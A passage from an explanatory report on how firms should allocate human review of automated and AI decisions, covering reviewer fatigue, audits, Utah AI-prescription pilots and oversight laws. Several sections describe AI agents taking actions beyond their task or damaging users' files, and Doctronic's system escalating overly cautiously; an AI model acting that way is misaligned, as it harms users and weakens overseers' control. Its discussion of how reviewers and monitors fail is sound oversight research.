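Kaza and colleagues used the measured error rates to choose how many objects to send to a person and which ones. For each possible workload, their method ranks the objects by expected saving, as a firm with a quota would, but calculates the savings using the person's error rates at that workload. It then chooses the workload with the highest total saving. In the worked example, this method would correctly reject the extra 1,000 reviews because it applies the higher error rate to all 1,800 cases.

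A second group of participants tried this policy and a simpler one that sent them seven randomly chosen objects per round. The selective policy led to clearly lower error costs. Most of the benefit probably came from choosing the right objects, not from varying the workload. In simulations, a version that chose objects selectively but kept the workload constant did almost as well.

The groups were small, with 18 usable participants in the first experiment and 14 in the second. Kaza and colleagues excluded anyone who completed less than 55% of the tasks, which removed 10 of the 28 people in the first experiment. Those people may have coped worst with the workload, so the measured decline could be too small.

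### Poor review without a heavy workload

Reviewers can also do badly when they have only a few cases. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) ran an online experiment in which 292 people, mostly students, predicted how American teenagers had ranked in a maths test. Each participant read 20 short profiles and received a recommendation for each one from either a statistical model or another person. One group had to accept the recommendations, while the other could change them.

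On average, the changes made the predictions less accurate. People were also less likely to adjust the recommendations with the largest errors, and when they did, they tended to make smaller adjustments. Those who could make changes still felt more confident in their predictions. A firm whose reviewers behaved like this would be better off without review, even if their time cost nothing.

Participants had no more information than the statistical model, received no feedback and mostly lived in Switzerland, so they had little chance of knowing which recommendations were wrong. In a summary on Oxford Law Blogs, Sele and Chugunova write that the result is likely to depend on the reviewer's expertise and access to information. A fraud reviewer who can phone the customer is in a much better position. But reducing the workload won't help a reviewer who can't tell good cases from bad ones.

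A high agreement rate doesn't show how often reviewers accept a system's errors. In Catalonia, officials use a tool called RisCanvi to assess the risk that prisoners will reoffend. According to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, they agree with it 96.8% of the time, although only 18% of its positive predictions are correct. The officials probably accept many wrong positive predictions, but these figures don't show how many, because the agreement rate may mostly reflect cases where the tool found a low risk.

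### Models of fatigue

Researchers have also built fatigue into systems that decide when to hand over a case to a person. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) presents FALCON, a method that decides whether to hand over each new case based on the case itself and how many cases the person has already handled in the session. During training, a penalty keeps the number of cases sent to the person within chosen limits.

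In the model, a person's accuracy first rises as they warm up, then falls along an S-shaped curve to a minimum. In one example curve, accuracy starts at 90%, reaches 100% and eventually falls towards 70%. Every case is assumed to add the same amount of fatigue, and accuracy resets at the start of each session.

Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four earlier methods on four sets of images, using simulated reviewers who followed such curves. FALCON's accuracy, averaged over all possible review rates, was 0.9 to 3 percentage points higher than the best earlier method's. When the fatigue pattern was known in advance, the advantage was 5 points for reviewers who tired quickly and less than 1 point for those who barely tired. A firm therefore needs to measure how quickly its reviewers tire before it can tell whether such a method would be worthwhile.

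Part of the test used the decline measured in a 1997 study of mammogram reading, in which radiologists' correct recall rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings in a row. FALCON also beat the other methods with this pattern, but the reviewers were again simulated and made their mistakes at random.

In the worked example, a fall of that size could cut the firm's review rate from 18% to 5% over a day, with no change in the cases or the cost of errors. At a catch rate of 78%, all three groups in the review band are still worth reviewing, though reviewing a case at p = 0.40 saves only 20 cents. At 66%, only the 500 cases at p = 0.15 are worth reviewing.

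Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simpler simulation to ask how many of an AI agent's actions a person should review. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a capacity of C reviews. Each review beyond C lowers the catch rate by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. The test set contains 125 actions, each with a risk score from 0 to 100. The system sends actions above a chosen score to the reviewer and approves the rest.

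| Reviewer's capacity | Best review rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Let through if the person reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The share of dangerous actions that get through is lowest when the person reviews 64% to 72% of all actions. Turan states that this result comes from the assumed fatigue curve. If reviewers never tired, reviewing everything would let nothing through. Even an exhausted reviewer in this model catches 20% of dangerous actions, while automatic approval catches none, so reviewing more actions does harm only by lowering the catch rate for later ones.

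The best review rate of 64% to 72% also depends on the test set, in which 83 of the 125 actions, or 66%, counted as dangerous. Even a perfect system for choosing cases would send 66% of these actions to the reviewer. Dangerous actions are much rarer in ordinary use, so the best rate there would probably be far lower. The simulation also minimises only danger, and including the cost of the reviewer's time would lower the best rate further.

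### Fewer and better-chosen cases

The most direct remedy is to stop reviewing cases where review saves little. In the worked example, dropping the 1,000 cases at p = 0.05 cuts the workload by more than half and, at the original error rates, loses only $2,100 a day in savings. If reviewers then miss fewer of the 195 bad cases among the other 800, each percentage-point drop in the miss rate saves $390 a day, so a six-point drop more than makes up for the loss.

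The order in which reviewers see cases also affects cost. If their catch rate falls from 78% to 66% over the day, the expected cost of reviewing a case rises by 24p dollars, which is $9.60 at p = 0.40 but only $1.20 at p = 0.05. So reviewers should see the cases with the highest p while they are fresh, even though reviewing a case at p = 0.15 saves more.

A firm could ask people to approve an AI agent's plans instead of its individual commands. Each decision would then cover many actions, and the high rejection rate for plans suggests that people read them. But the agent's commands may not all follow the approved plan, so the system would still need to check them automatically.

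Prompts also have to tell people enough about an action's consequences for them to judge it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do. Because the analysis covered only reports of damage, it doesn't show how often letting agents act without asking causes damage.

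### Rest and test cases

At $40 per paid hour, a ten-minute break costs the firm $6.67. If it restores a reviewer's catch rate from 66% to 78%, it saves an average of $3.27 per case across the 1,800 cases in the worked example, so it pays for itself after three cases. But it is unclear whether a ten-minute break has this effect. Kaza and colleagues let participants rest between rounds but had no group that worked without rest, and FALCON assumes that reviewers recover between sessions. A firm would have to test the effect itself by comparing error rates before and after breaks.

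To do that, the firm needs cases whose right answers it already knows. Suppose it mixes 20 known bad cases into the day's work. Reviewers who miss 10% of bad cases will probably miss about two of these, and reviewers who miss half will probably miss about ten. An alarm set to go off at six or more misses has about a 1% chance of going off at the 10% miss rate and about a 98% chance at the 50% rate. The 20 reviews cost $100, while sending 1,800 cases to reviewers who miss half of the bad ones costs the firm an extra $19,600 a day. Detecting a rise in the miss rate from 10% to 15% would take hundreds of test cases.

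The test cases have to look like real ones and appear at different times of day. Otherwise, the firm measures only how reviewers behave when they recognise a test or have just started work.

Test cases may also keep reviewers alert, but the effect could be brief. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people checked an AI agent's work for hidden defects after seeing it fail visibly. They resolved 12 of 24 defects when the defective task came immediately after the failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small, and a visible failure isn't quite the same as a test case, but the results suggest that one test case a day wouldn't be enough to keep reviewers careful.

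Yu, Jia and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and checking long runs of approvals. Long runs are an imperfect warning sign, because careful reviewers produce them too. In the worked example, a reviewer with the original error rates approves about 91% of the cases at p = 0.05, so the chance that they approve all of any given 30 of these cases is 5%. A long run is a good reason to recheck some of the cases, but not to discipline the reviewer.

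### Rules that users write in advance

People can also reduce the number of prompts with standing rules, which set in advance what an agent may do. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. About 5% of users allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python, which can run almost any code. These rules save time, but they automatically approve actions whose risk the user hasn't seen. Auto mode ignores the broadest rules so that its own check can still examine the actions.

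A rule that people write after approving the same request many times may not reflect what they want. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they respond to agents' requests. How closely they checked the requests depended partly on time pressure and on how much they trusted the agent. Salerno and colleagues therefore advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may be a sign of fatigue. If a tool offers to "always allow" a command after ten quick approvals, it could create a permanent rule from approvals that people gave because they were tired.

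Careful rules written in advance might avoid this problem. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task, such as reading private messages or buying travel insurance. One group approved or denied every action. A second group had an automated check that handled some actions and asked them about the rest. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

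| Method | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions approved when the system asked | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking about every action | 18.0 | 40% | 60% |
| Automated check | 10.0 | 46% | 54% |
| User's own rules | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

The people who wrote rules saw fewer prompts but blocked the fewest unrequested actions. They set 81% of their rules to "ask", which left most decisions for later, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went through in this group, only 15 were allowed automatically by a rule. The group also didn't reliably save time once the time spent writing rules was counted.

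Fewer prompts therefore don't guarantee more careful answers. The automated check sent all seven unrequested actions to the person, as a good system for choosing cases should, but people still approved nearly half of them. Some may have wanted the extra help, since 88% of those who decided on every action allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. The session also lasted only about 11 minutes, too short for rules to save much time or for people to become very tired. After Yan's correction for multiple comparisons, the difference between the rule-writing group and the automated-check group could be due to chance.

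A standing rule reduces the reviewer's workload only if it settles the decision. "Never delete files outside this project" does, but "ask before deleting" leaves the decision to a person who may be tired by then. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that stating a task's limits also helps the agent. When they added these limits to the requests and reran all 128 tasks with each of the three agents, no agent tried to exceed them, so a reviewer would have had nothing to catch.

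## What reviewed cases teach the system

A bank eventually finds out whether an applicant repays a loan, but only if it approves the loan. Researchers call such data selective labels, because only some cases ever get a label, or correct answer.

Which cases get a label depends on the system. A card issuer usually learns within a few months whether an approved payment was fraudulent, because cardholders complain about charges they didn't make. An insurer that pays a padded claim may never find out. In the question-answering system that Saketos and colleagues study, only a review reveals whether the language model's answer was right.

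A human review settles the current case and provides information about similar future cases. The value of that information lowers the full price of the review.

Selective labels can also distort a model's training data. In the worked example, 13.6% of the 1,800 reviewed cases are bad, compared with about 5% of all 10,000. A model trained only on reviewed cases would have no examples from the 8,000 safest ones.

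### A new type of case

Suppose, again with invented figures, that an insurer starts receiving 1,000 claims of a new type each week. A wrong approval costs $200, a wrong denial $40 and a review $12. Either 1% or 10% of the claims are bad, and the insurer considers the two equally likely. Reviewers make no mistakes, and the insurer never learns whether a claim it approved without review was bad.

| Share of bad claims | Approve | Deny | Review | Cheapest |
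|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2.00 | $39.60 | $12.00 | Approve |
| 10% | $20.00 | $36.00 | $12.00 | Review |
| Unknown, 5.5% on average | $11.00 | $37.80 | $12.00 | Approve |

An insurer that considers only the present claim approves it, because $11 is less than $12. The approval provides no new information, so the estimate stays at 5.5% and the insurer approves the next claim too. If the true share is 10%, the insurer loses $8,000 a week compared with reviewing, and it cannot discover this from its records.

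Reviewing 100 claims costs only $100 more than approving them. Knowing the true share of bad claims would save $8,000 a week if it is 10% and nothing if it is 1%, or $4,000 a week on average. The 100 reviews provide nearly all of this benefit, because they would find about ten bad claims in the first case and about one in the second. If the insurer keeps reviewing this type of claim when it finds at least five bad ones and otherwise approves the rest, it would make the wrong choice about 2% of the time if the true share is 10%, and less than 1% of the time if it is 1%. The expected saving is about $3,890 a week.

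Even a single review is worthwhile. It has a 5.5% chance of finding a bad claim, which would raise the probability of the higher share from 50% to 91% and justify reviewing later claims. That chance is worth an average of $350 a week, and the review costs $1 more than an approval, so the full price of the first review is well below zero.

Later reviews are worth much less. If the first 100 include just one bad claim, the odds are about 1,250 to 1 against the 10% share of bad claims. Another 100 reviews would then cost about $1,000 more than approving the claims, and the insurer would learn almost nothing new from them. The value of a review also depends on how many similar claims are still to come. The first 100 reviews recover their cost after about 26 more claims, but reviewing a claim unlike any other has no value for later decisions, however uncertain the claim is.

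### How algorithms value an answer

A real firm can rarely narrow the possibilities down to two. KL-PBD, the learning method of Saketos and colleagues, starts by assuming that the language model is always wrong, and raises its estimate of the model's accuracy only as reviews justify it. For each level of the model's confidence, it calculates the lowest accuracy that is still plausible given the completed reviews, then decides as if that figure were true. When reviewers have a long queue, it sends them fewer questions for the sake of learning.

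The low starting estimate keeps a few early correct answers from ending review too soon. Suppose the model is right 60% of the time at some confidence level, and its first three reviewed answers happen to be correct. A system that used the plain average would estimate its accuracy at 100% and stop reviewing, so it would never get the human answers that could correct the estimate. With the settings in the paper's main tests, KL-PBD would estimate the accuracy at about 1% after three correct answers. If waiting cost nothing, it would need 49 correct answers in a row before it stopped reviewing.

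Saketos and colleagues measure the extra loss from learning by comparing KL-PBD with an ideal policy that knows the model's accuracy from the start and faces the same queue. They prove that if every confidence level is clearly worth reviewing or clearly not, the total extra loss grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions, so going from 10,000 questions to 100,000 adds about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. In the worst case, the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of questions, so the extra loss per question still shrinks towards zero. They also prove that no method can do much better in general.

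In the tests, the system generated 20 answers to each question and used the share that agreed as its measure of confidence. A version of the method that treated this share as the true accuracy did about as well as KL-PBD on two sets of maths questions. On medical exam questions, even unanimous answers were right only 79% or 68% of the time, depending on the model, and this version's extra cost was 20 to 65 times that of the best learning method, a less cautious variant of KL-PBD. That variant had the lowest extra cost in all six tests, as little as a quarter of the standard version's, so KL-PBD's caution seems to lead to more reviews than necessary.

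Lykouris and Weng apply a similar idea to social media posts but find that it isn't enough. They start with a rule that values each review as if it would avoid the largest loss still plausible for that type of post. This encourages reviews of unfamiliar types, but it counts only the loss avoided on the current post. The reviewer's label can be worth much more than that, because it may show that the system's usual decision for the whole type is wrong.

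In the insurer's example, if the true share of bad claims is 10%, the first review could be expected to save at most $8 on its own claim. If a busy afternoon added $10 to the price of a review, a rule that counted only this saving would approve the claim without review, even though the reviewer's answer would be worth $350 over the following week.

Lykouris and Weng therefore reserve some reviews for collecting labels. When a post arrives, their system estimates how much it might lose by wrongly keeping or removing posts of that type. If the possible loss is large enough, the post joins a separate queue that reviewers serve first. This queue holds at most one post, so learning can't use up the reviewers' time. Lykouris and Weng point out that setting aside a fixed part of the staff to label posts would waste capacity when the number of arriving posts changes.

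The paper proves that the average extra loss has two parts. One comes from limited review capacity and remains even when the system knows how harmful each type of post is. The other comes from having to learn this, and it halves each time the running time quadruples. The loss from learning also grows with the number of types, which can be huge if the system defines them by the words in a post. Another version of the system reduces this loss by using what it learns about one type to judge others with similar features.

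### When the reviewer is wrong

Both guarantees assume that reviewers are always right. If they aren't, each answer gives the system less information. Suppose the insurer's reviewers approve 10% of the bad claims and deny 5% of the good ones, as in the worked example. If 1% of claims are bad, they would deny about 6 of the first 100, compared with 1 if they made no mistakes. If 10% are bad, they would deny 13 or 14, compared with 10.

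These results are much harder to tell apart. When the true share is 10%, the insurer will wrongly approve the rest about 19% of the time, even if it knows its reviewers' error rates and chooses the best cutoff. Reviewers' mistakes also make reviewing more expensive, so knowing the true share is worth $2,100 a week instead of $4,000.

If the insurer doesn't know how often its reviewers make mistakes, more reviews won't correct its estimate of how many claims are bad. When reviewers deny 6 claims in 100, the insurer might wrongly conclude that 6% of claims are bad, and 10,000 reviews would only make it more certain of that figure. Test cases with known answers let the insurer measure reviewers' error rates, which helps it learn about the claims as well as monitor the reviewers.

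### Random audits

Both methods also assume that the share of bad cases within each type stays the same over time. But fraudsters change their tactics, and software updates change what AI agents do. If a system has stopped reviewing a type of case that later becomes more dangerous, it may get no new labels to reveal the change.

A random audit sends a small share of automatic decisions to a person, even though the system is confident about them. The selection has to be random because a sample of suspicious-looking cases can't show how often the ordinary ones are bad. In the worked example, the firm loses $8,000 a day if it approves all of its 8,000 safest cases and 3% of them are bad instead of 1%. Its ordinary reviews would not reveal this rise because none of these cases are in the review band.

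Suppose the firm audits 1% of these cases, or 80 a day. Each audit costs $5 and avoids an average loss of $2, so the audits cost a net $240 a day. Over five days, the firm would expect to find four bad cases at the old rate and twelve at the new one. An alarm set for eight or more bad cases would have about a 5% chance of going off at the old rate and about a 91% chance at the new one.

Auditing 400 cases a day would give the same evidence in one day, at an extra net cost of $960 a day. Finding the rise four days sooner would save about $32,000, so the larger audit is worthwhile if such rises happen more often than about once every 33 days. A firm might expect rises this frequent just after it installs a new model. Once the model has a long, stable record, the firm can reduce the audits, but it shouldn't stop them, because old results don't show what has changed since.

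Automatic denials need audits too. In the worked example, reviewing a case at p = 0.90 costs only $1 more than denying it. For loans, however, a review gives only the reviewer's opinion, and the lender can learn whether an applicant will repay only by approving the loan. Approving a random case at p = 0.90 costs an average of $176 more than denying it. At p = 0.40 the difference is $56, so a lender that wants to experiment should start with the applicants it came closest to approving.

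### Utah's schedule for AI prescriptions

In October 2026, Nolla Health started a pilot in Utah in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes how the amount of review falls over three stages. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently review and approve every prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, for up to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the third stage, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the system has passed to a clinician.

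To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for twelve months and requires all parties to sign any change to the plan, so the company can't reduce the reviews on its own.

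In the first stage, a physician can stop a bad prescription before it reaches the patient. In the second, review comes too late for that, so it is mainly useful for learning about the system, though the physician can still correct a treatment early.

The 95% requirement is a reasonable test of the system's general accuracy. If physicians would agree with 90% of its prescriptions in the long run, it would have about a 6% chance of reaching 95% agreement on 100 independent cases. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, says the company tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

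Requiring no serious adverse events provides much weaker evidence. Even if 500 patients had none, the true rate could still be about one in 170. This matters less for acne creams than for stronger drugs.

The 10% sample could also be too small to detect a decline. If the system treats 200 patients a month, a physician audits 20. A fall in agreement from 95% to 90% would raise the expected disagreements from one to two, which nobody could distinguish from chance. The number of cases audited matters more than the percentage, so a small programme needs a higher audit rate than a large one.

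Utah has a stricter schedule for Legion, a company whose AI system renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, a physician checks each of the first 250 requests before the prescription goes to the pharmacy, and the rate of agreement with the system's decisions must exceed 98%. Physicians review the next 1,000 requests after the prescription has gone to the pharmacy, and agreement must exceed 99%. After that, random samples are reviewed monthly.

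Targets as high as 98% may be hard to meet, partly because physicians disagree with each other. In a third Utah pilot, Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions for 191 common drugs. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the system recommended in the first five months. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case and usually disagreed with the first. At least one of the two accepted the renewal in 97% of cases.

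The Doctronic results also show why audits should cover both kinds of decision. The system declined to recommend renewal in 28% of cases and passed them to a clinician. Physicians considered 31% of the clinical escalations overly cautious, which a review of the recommended renewals alone would have missed. Doctronic says it can now adjust the system to approve more requests. But the physicians worked for Doctronic, and the state has started its own review of the results.

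An agreement rate also counts every disagreement equally, whether it concerns a missing detail or a dangerous dose. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that Doctronic rated its early disagreements by medical risk, none above "minor-to-moderate". Such ratings are more useful than a count for deciding how much review to keep, because one dangerous renewal can be worse than many unnecessary calls to a doctor.

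## Legal limits on automatic decisions and who bears the cost

The firm in the worked example could approve, deny or review any case. In some fields the law forbids one of these options, usually automatic denial. The firm must then choose between the other two, even when the forbidden option would have been cheapest.

### What the law requires

Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, health insurers may use software to approve care, but not to deny, delay or change it on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor or another qualified clinician may do that, after considering the patient's own history and the treating doctor's recommendation. Texas and Arizona passed similar laws in 2025.

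The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers many more kinds of decision. Green (2022) explains in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by national or EU law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A lender that relies on the contract or consent exception may deny a loan automatically, but it must let the applicant ask for human intervention and contest the result. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a credit agency's score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

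Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision that would let firms automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that the member states' first compromise draft appeared to drop this change. The member states settled their negotiating position in October 2026, but White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that talks can't start until the European Parliament has agreed its own. The existing Article 22 applies until the talks finish.

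The EU's AI Act separately requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them, override any output and stop them. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act generally doesn't require a person to review each case. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Except in some police and border uses, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

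Requiring two reviewers to agree on a denial mainly protects the person under suspicion. The firm's reviewers wrongly deny 5% of good cases. If they made their mistakes independently, the rule would reduce that share to 0.25%. But it would also raise the share of bad cases they approve from 10% to 19%, and the firm would pay for two reviews.

The oversight duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment and credit assessment. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives a start date of 2 August 2028. The high-risk list exempts systems that detect financial fraud, so these duties probably won't apply to a card-payment filter.

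| Duty | Example | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Review before denial | SB 1120 | Removes automatic denial |
| Review on request | GDPR, contract and consent exceptions | Adds the cost of requested reviews to automatic denial |
| Ability to intervene | AI Act, from December 2027 | Adds a cost for oversight but leaves all three options open |

### The cost of each duty

The worked example, which uses invented figures, shows how much these duties differ. When automatic denial is illegal, the firm compares only the cost of approval, pA, with the price of a review, r. If reviewers are perfect, the firm should review every case whose probability of being bad, p, is above r/A, with no upper threshold.

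| Price of a review | Reviews a day, automatic denial legal | Reviews a day, automatic denial illegal | Extra cost to the firm a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 1,800 | 2,000 | $200 |
| $25 | 500 | 1,000 | $4,500 |
| $100 | 0 | 200 | $36,000 |

When a review costs $5, the law affects only the 200 cases at p = 0.90, where a review costs $1 more than a denial. At $25, the firm would also have denied the 300 cases at p = 0.40 without the law, so the law adds 500 reviews. At $100, the firm reviews only the riskiest group and approves the cases at p = 0.40, because the expected loss from approving one is $80, less than the cost of a review. When reviews are expensive, a law meant to prevent careless denials can therefore lead the firm to approve risky cases without reviewing them.

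Reviewing denials only on request costs much less than reviewing every denial in advance. Of the 200 applicants at p = 0.90, 20 are good customers. Suppose the firm denies all 200 automatically, and 30% of the good customers and 10% of the others ask for a review. A perfect reviewer would handle 24 requests and correct six wrong denials, or one for every four reviews. Reviewing all 200 applicants before denial would correct 20, or one for every ten reviews.

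| Duty, for the 200 cases at p = 0.90 | Reviews | Wrong denials corrected by perfect reviewers | Extra cost, perfect reviewers | Extra cost, reviewers who make mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| Review on request | 24 | 6 | Saves $120 | $252 |
| Review before denial | 200 | 20 | $200 | $3,840 |

Review before denial is expensive because the firm's real reviewers mistakenly approve some bad cases. Of the 200 cases, 180 are bad, and each bad case they approve costs $200.

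Requests are efficient here because good customers are more likely to make them, but 14 of the 20 still never get a review. Green objects that this kind of right puts the burden on people who have already been harmed. Many don't know they can ask or don't have the time, and a correction may come too late to help.

Keeping a person available to intervene adds a roughly fixed cost. One full-time overseer at $320 a day would add about three cents per case at the firm's volume of 10,000 cases a day. This doesn't change the thresholds, but one person can check only a small fraction of the decisions.

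### Too few reviewers for the law

A shortage of reviewers makes a ban on automatic denial much more expensive. If reviewers make no mistakes and each review costs $5, the firm's expected daily costs are as follows.

| Reviews available a day | Automatic denial legal | Automatic denial illegal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $49,000 | $101,000 | $52,000 |
| 300 | $41,500 | $58,500 | $17,000 |
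| 600 | $34,600 | $41,000 | $6,400 |
| 2,000 | $25,800 | $26,000 | $200 |

The ban also changes which cases the firm should review first. With 600 reviews, the firm used to review all the cases at p = 0.15 and deny those at p = 0.90 without review. Now it has to start with the cases at p = 0.90, because it would otherwise have to approve them at an expected cost of $180 each. Reviewers spend a third of their time on cases that the machine would have denied correctly nine times in ten, and the firm approves 400 of the cases at p = 0.15 without review.

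The firm could let cases wait instead, but it has time for only 600 reviews a day, so the backlog would grow by 1,400 cases a day. SB 1120 partly rules this out by forbidding software to delay care. A firm that wants neither a backlog nor extra approvals needs about 31 reviewers, three more than it would need without the ban.

### Review in name only

A firm can also obey the letter of such a law by having a person sign denials without reading them. In March 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A system called PxDx compared each patient's diagnosis with the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for it, and doctors signed the denials for mismatches in batches. At that average, 300,000 denials would have taken about 100 hours of doctors' time,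 compared with 30,000 hours at six minutes each.

Cigna disputed the report, saying that PxDx was a simple sorting tool for common, low-cost services and that it denied nobody care because doctors had already provided the treatment. That addresses the concern about delayed treatment, but a patient may still have to pay the bill. Policyholders sued in California later in 2023, and in 2025 a federal judge allowed part of the case to go ahead.

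The worked example shows why a firm might have reviewers sign denials without really reviewing them. At $50 an hour, 1.2 seconds of a reviewer's time costs less than two cents, so signing all 200 denials at p = 0.90 would cost about $3 a day. Real reviews by people who make mistakes would cost the firm $3,840 a day more than automatic denial, so empty reviews would save it about $1.4 million a year. If regulators had a 10% chance of catching the firm each year, the fine would have to exceed $14 million to remove the incentive. Fines can be far larger. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine against Uber to automated decisions under Article 22.

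Regulators have tried to rule out empty reviews. Green quotes the UK data protection regulator as saying that Article 22 still covers a decision that a person has "rubber-stamped". Some official guidance treats very frequent agreement with the machine as a warning sign, but even a perfect reviewer would confirm 90% of the denials at p = 0.90.

The time reviewers spend on each file is better evidence of whether they read it, because nobody can read a medical record in 1.2 seconds. An auditor could also plant five valid claims among the proposed denials. Someone who signs everything would deny all five, while reviewers with the firm's error rates would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of doing so. SB 1120 sets no minimum time per case, so enforcing its requirement to consider the patient's history depends on checks like these.

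### Green's case against relying on oversight

Even sincere reviewers may trust an algorithm more than they should. Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted fully automated decisions, 14 stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining the term precisely. He argues that most of the evidence shows people can't reliably do what these policies expect of them. In London, for example, police officers judged face recognition matches to be correct at three times the true rate.

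His second argument is that once a government adopts such a policy, the promise of oversight makes a doubtful system look safe, and when the system fails, the blame falls on whoever was supposed to catch the error. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false face match, the police chief blamed poor detective work. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

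Green finds a similar problem in *State v. Loomis*. Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score is useful only if it can change some sentences, so the court needed to ask whether COMPAS was accurate and fair enough to do that.

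The main reply is that a person can correct errors the machine can't detect and can hear an appeal. Green himself cites a study of child welfare screening in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff, who could compare the algorithm's score with case records and callers' reports, overrode many of its errors. An applicant can likewise tell a reviewer that two people with the same name share a credit file, which a model can't detect without input from the applicant.

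Green proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all, and test whether staff make better decisions with it than without it. The public or an elected body would then need to approve the plan. He doesn't want governments simply to remove people, but he accepts that too much human involvement could make the results worse for simple decisions where an algorithm has proved reliable.

Green's argument is strongest against using oversight to excuse a system that nobody would trust alone, and weaker against review of selected cases. A well-calibrated model can give a case a 15% chance of being bad without being faulty, and a reviewer who can make a phone call may find out whether the case is bad. The firm can measure whether its reviewers do this, and Green's demand for evidence before adoption would require that measurement.

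### Costs outside the operator's accounts

So far, A and D have included only the firm's own costs, but other people bear some of the harm. A wrong denial costs the firm $40 in lost business. Suppose it also costs the applicant $160, perhaps because they have to take a more expensive loan elsewhere. D is then $200, and the expected cost of denying a case at p = 0.90 rises from $4 to $20. A $5 review by a perfect reviewer is worthwhile if the harm to the applicant is above $10, so in this example a ban on automatic denial can make people better off overall while costing the firm money.

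The difference is greater without reviewers. The firm would deny the 300 cases at p = 0.40, which saves it $16,800 a day compared with approving them. The 180 good customers in that group would lose $28,800.

Wrong denials are profitable for some operators. An insurer that refuses a valid $300 claim keeps the $300 unless the patient appeals. If few patients do, D is negative in the insurer's own accounts, and reviewing claims before denying them cannot pay for itself. This is probably the best economic argument for laws like SB 1120.

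Compensation could in theory have the same effect as a ban. If the firm had to pay $160 for every wrong denial, it would choose to review the cases at p = 0.90. But this requires finding out which denials were wrong, which is rarely possible for loans.

Counting applicants' costs doesn't always favour more review, because good customers have to wait for it. At p = 0.05, review by the firm's real reviewers saves $2.10 per case. If the wait costs each good customer $3, the average cost to applicants is $2.85 per case, so automatic approval would be better for the firm and applicants combined. Wrong approvals can also harm people outside the transaction. When a platform wrongly leaves a threat online, most of the harm falls on the person it targets, so a platform that counts only its own losses will set A too low.

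### Unequal accuracy between groups

Averages can also hide differences between groups of applicants. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) tested classifiers that answer only when they are confident, on five image and text datasets. Stricter confidence cutoffs raised average accuracy but often widened the gap between groups, and accuracy fell for some groups.

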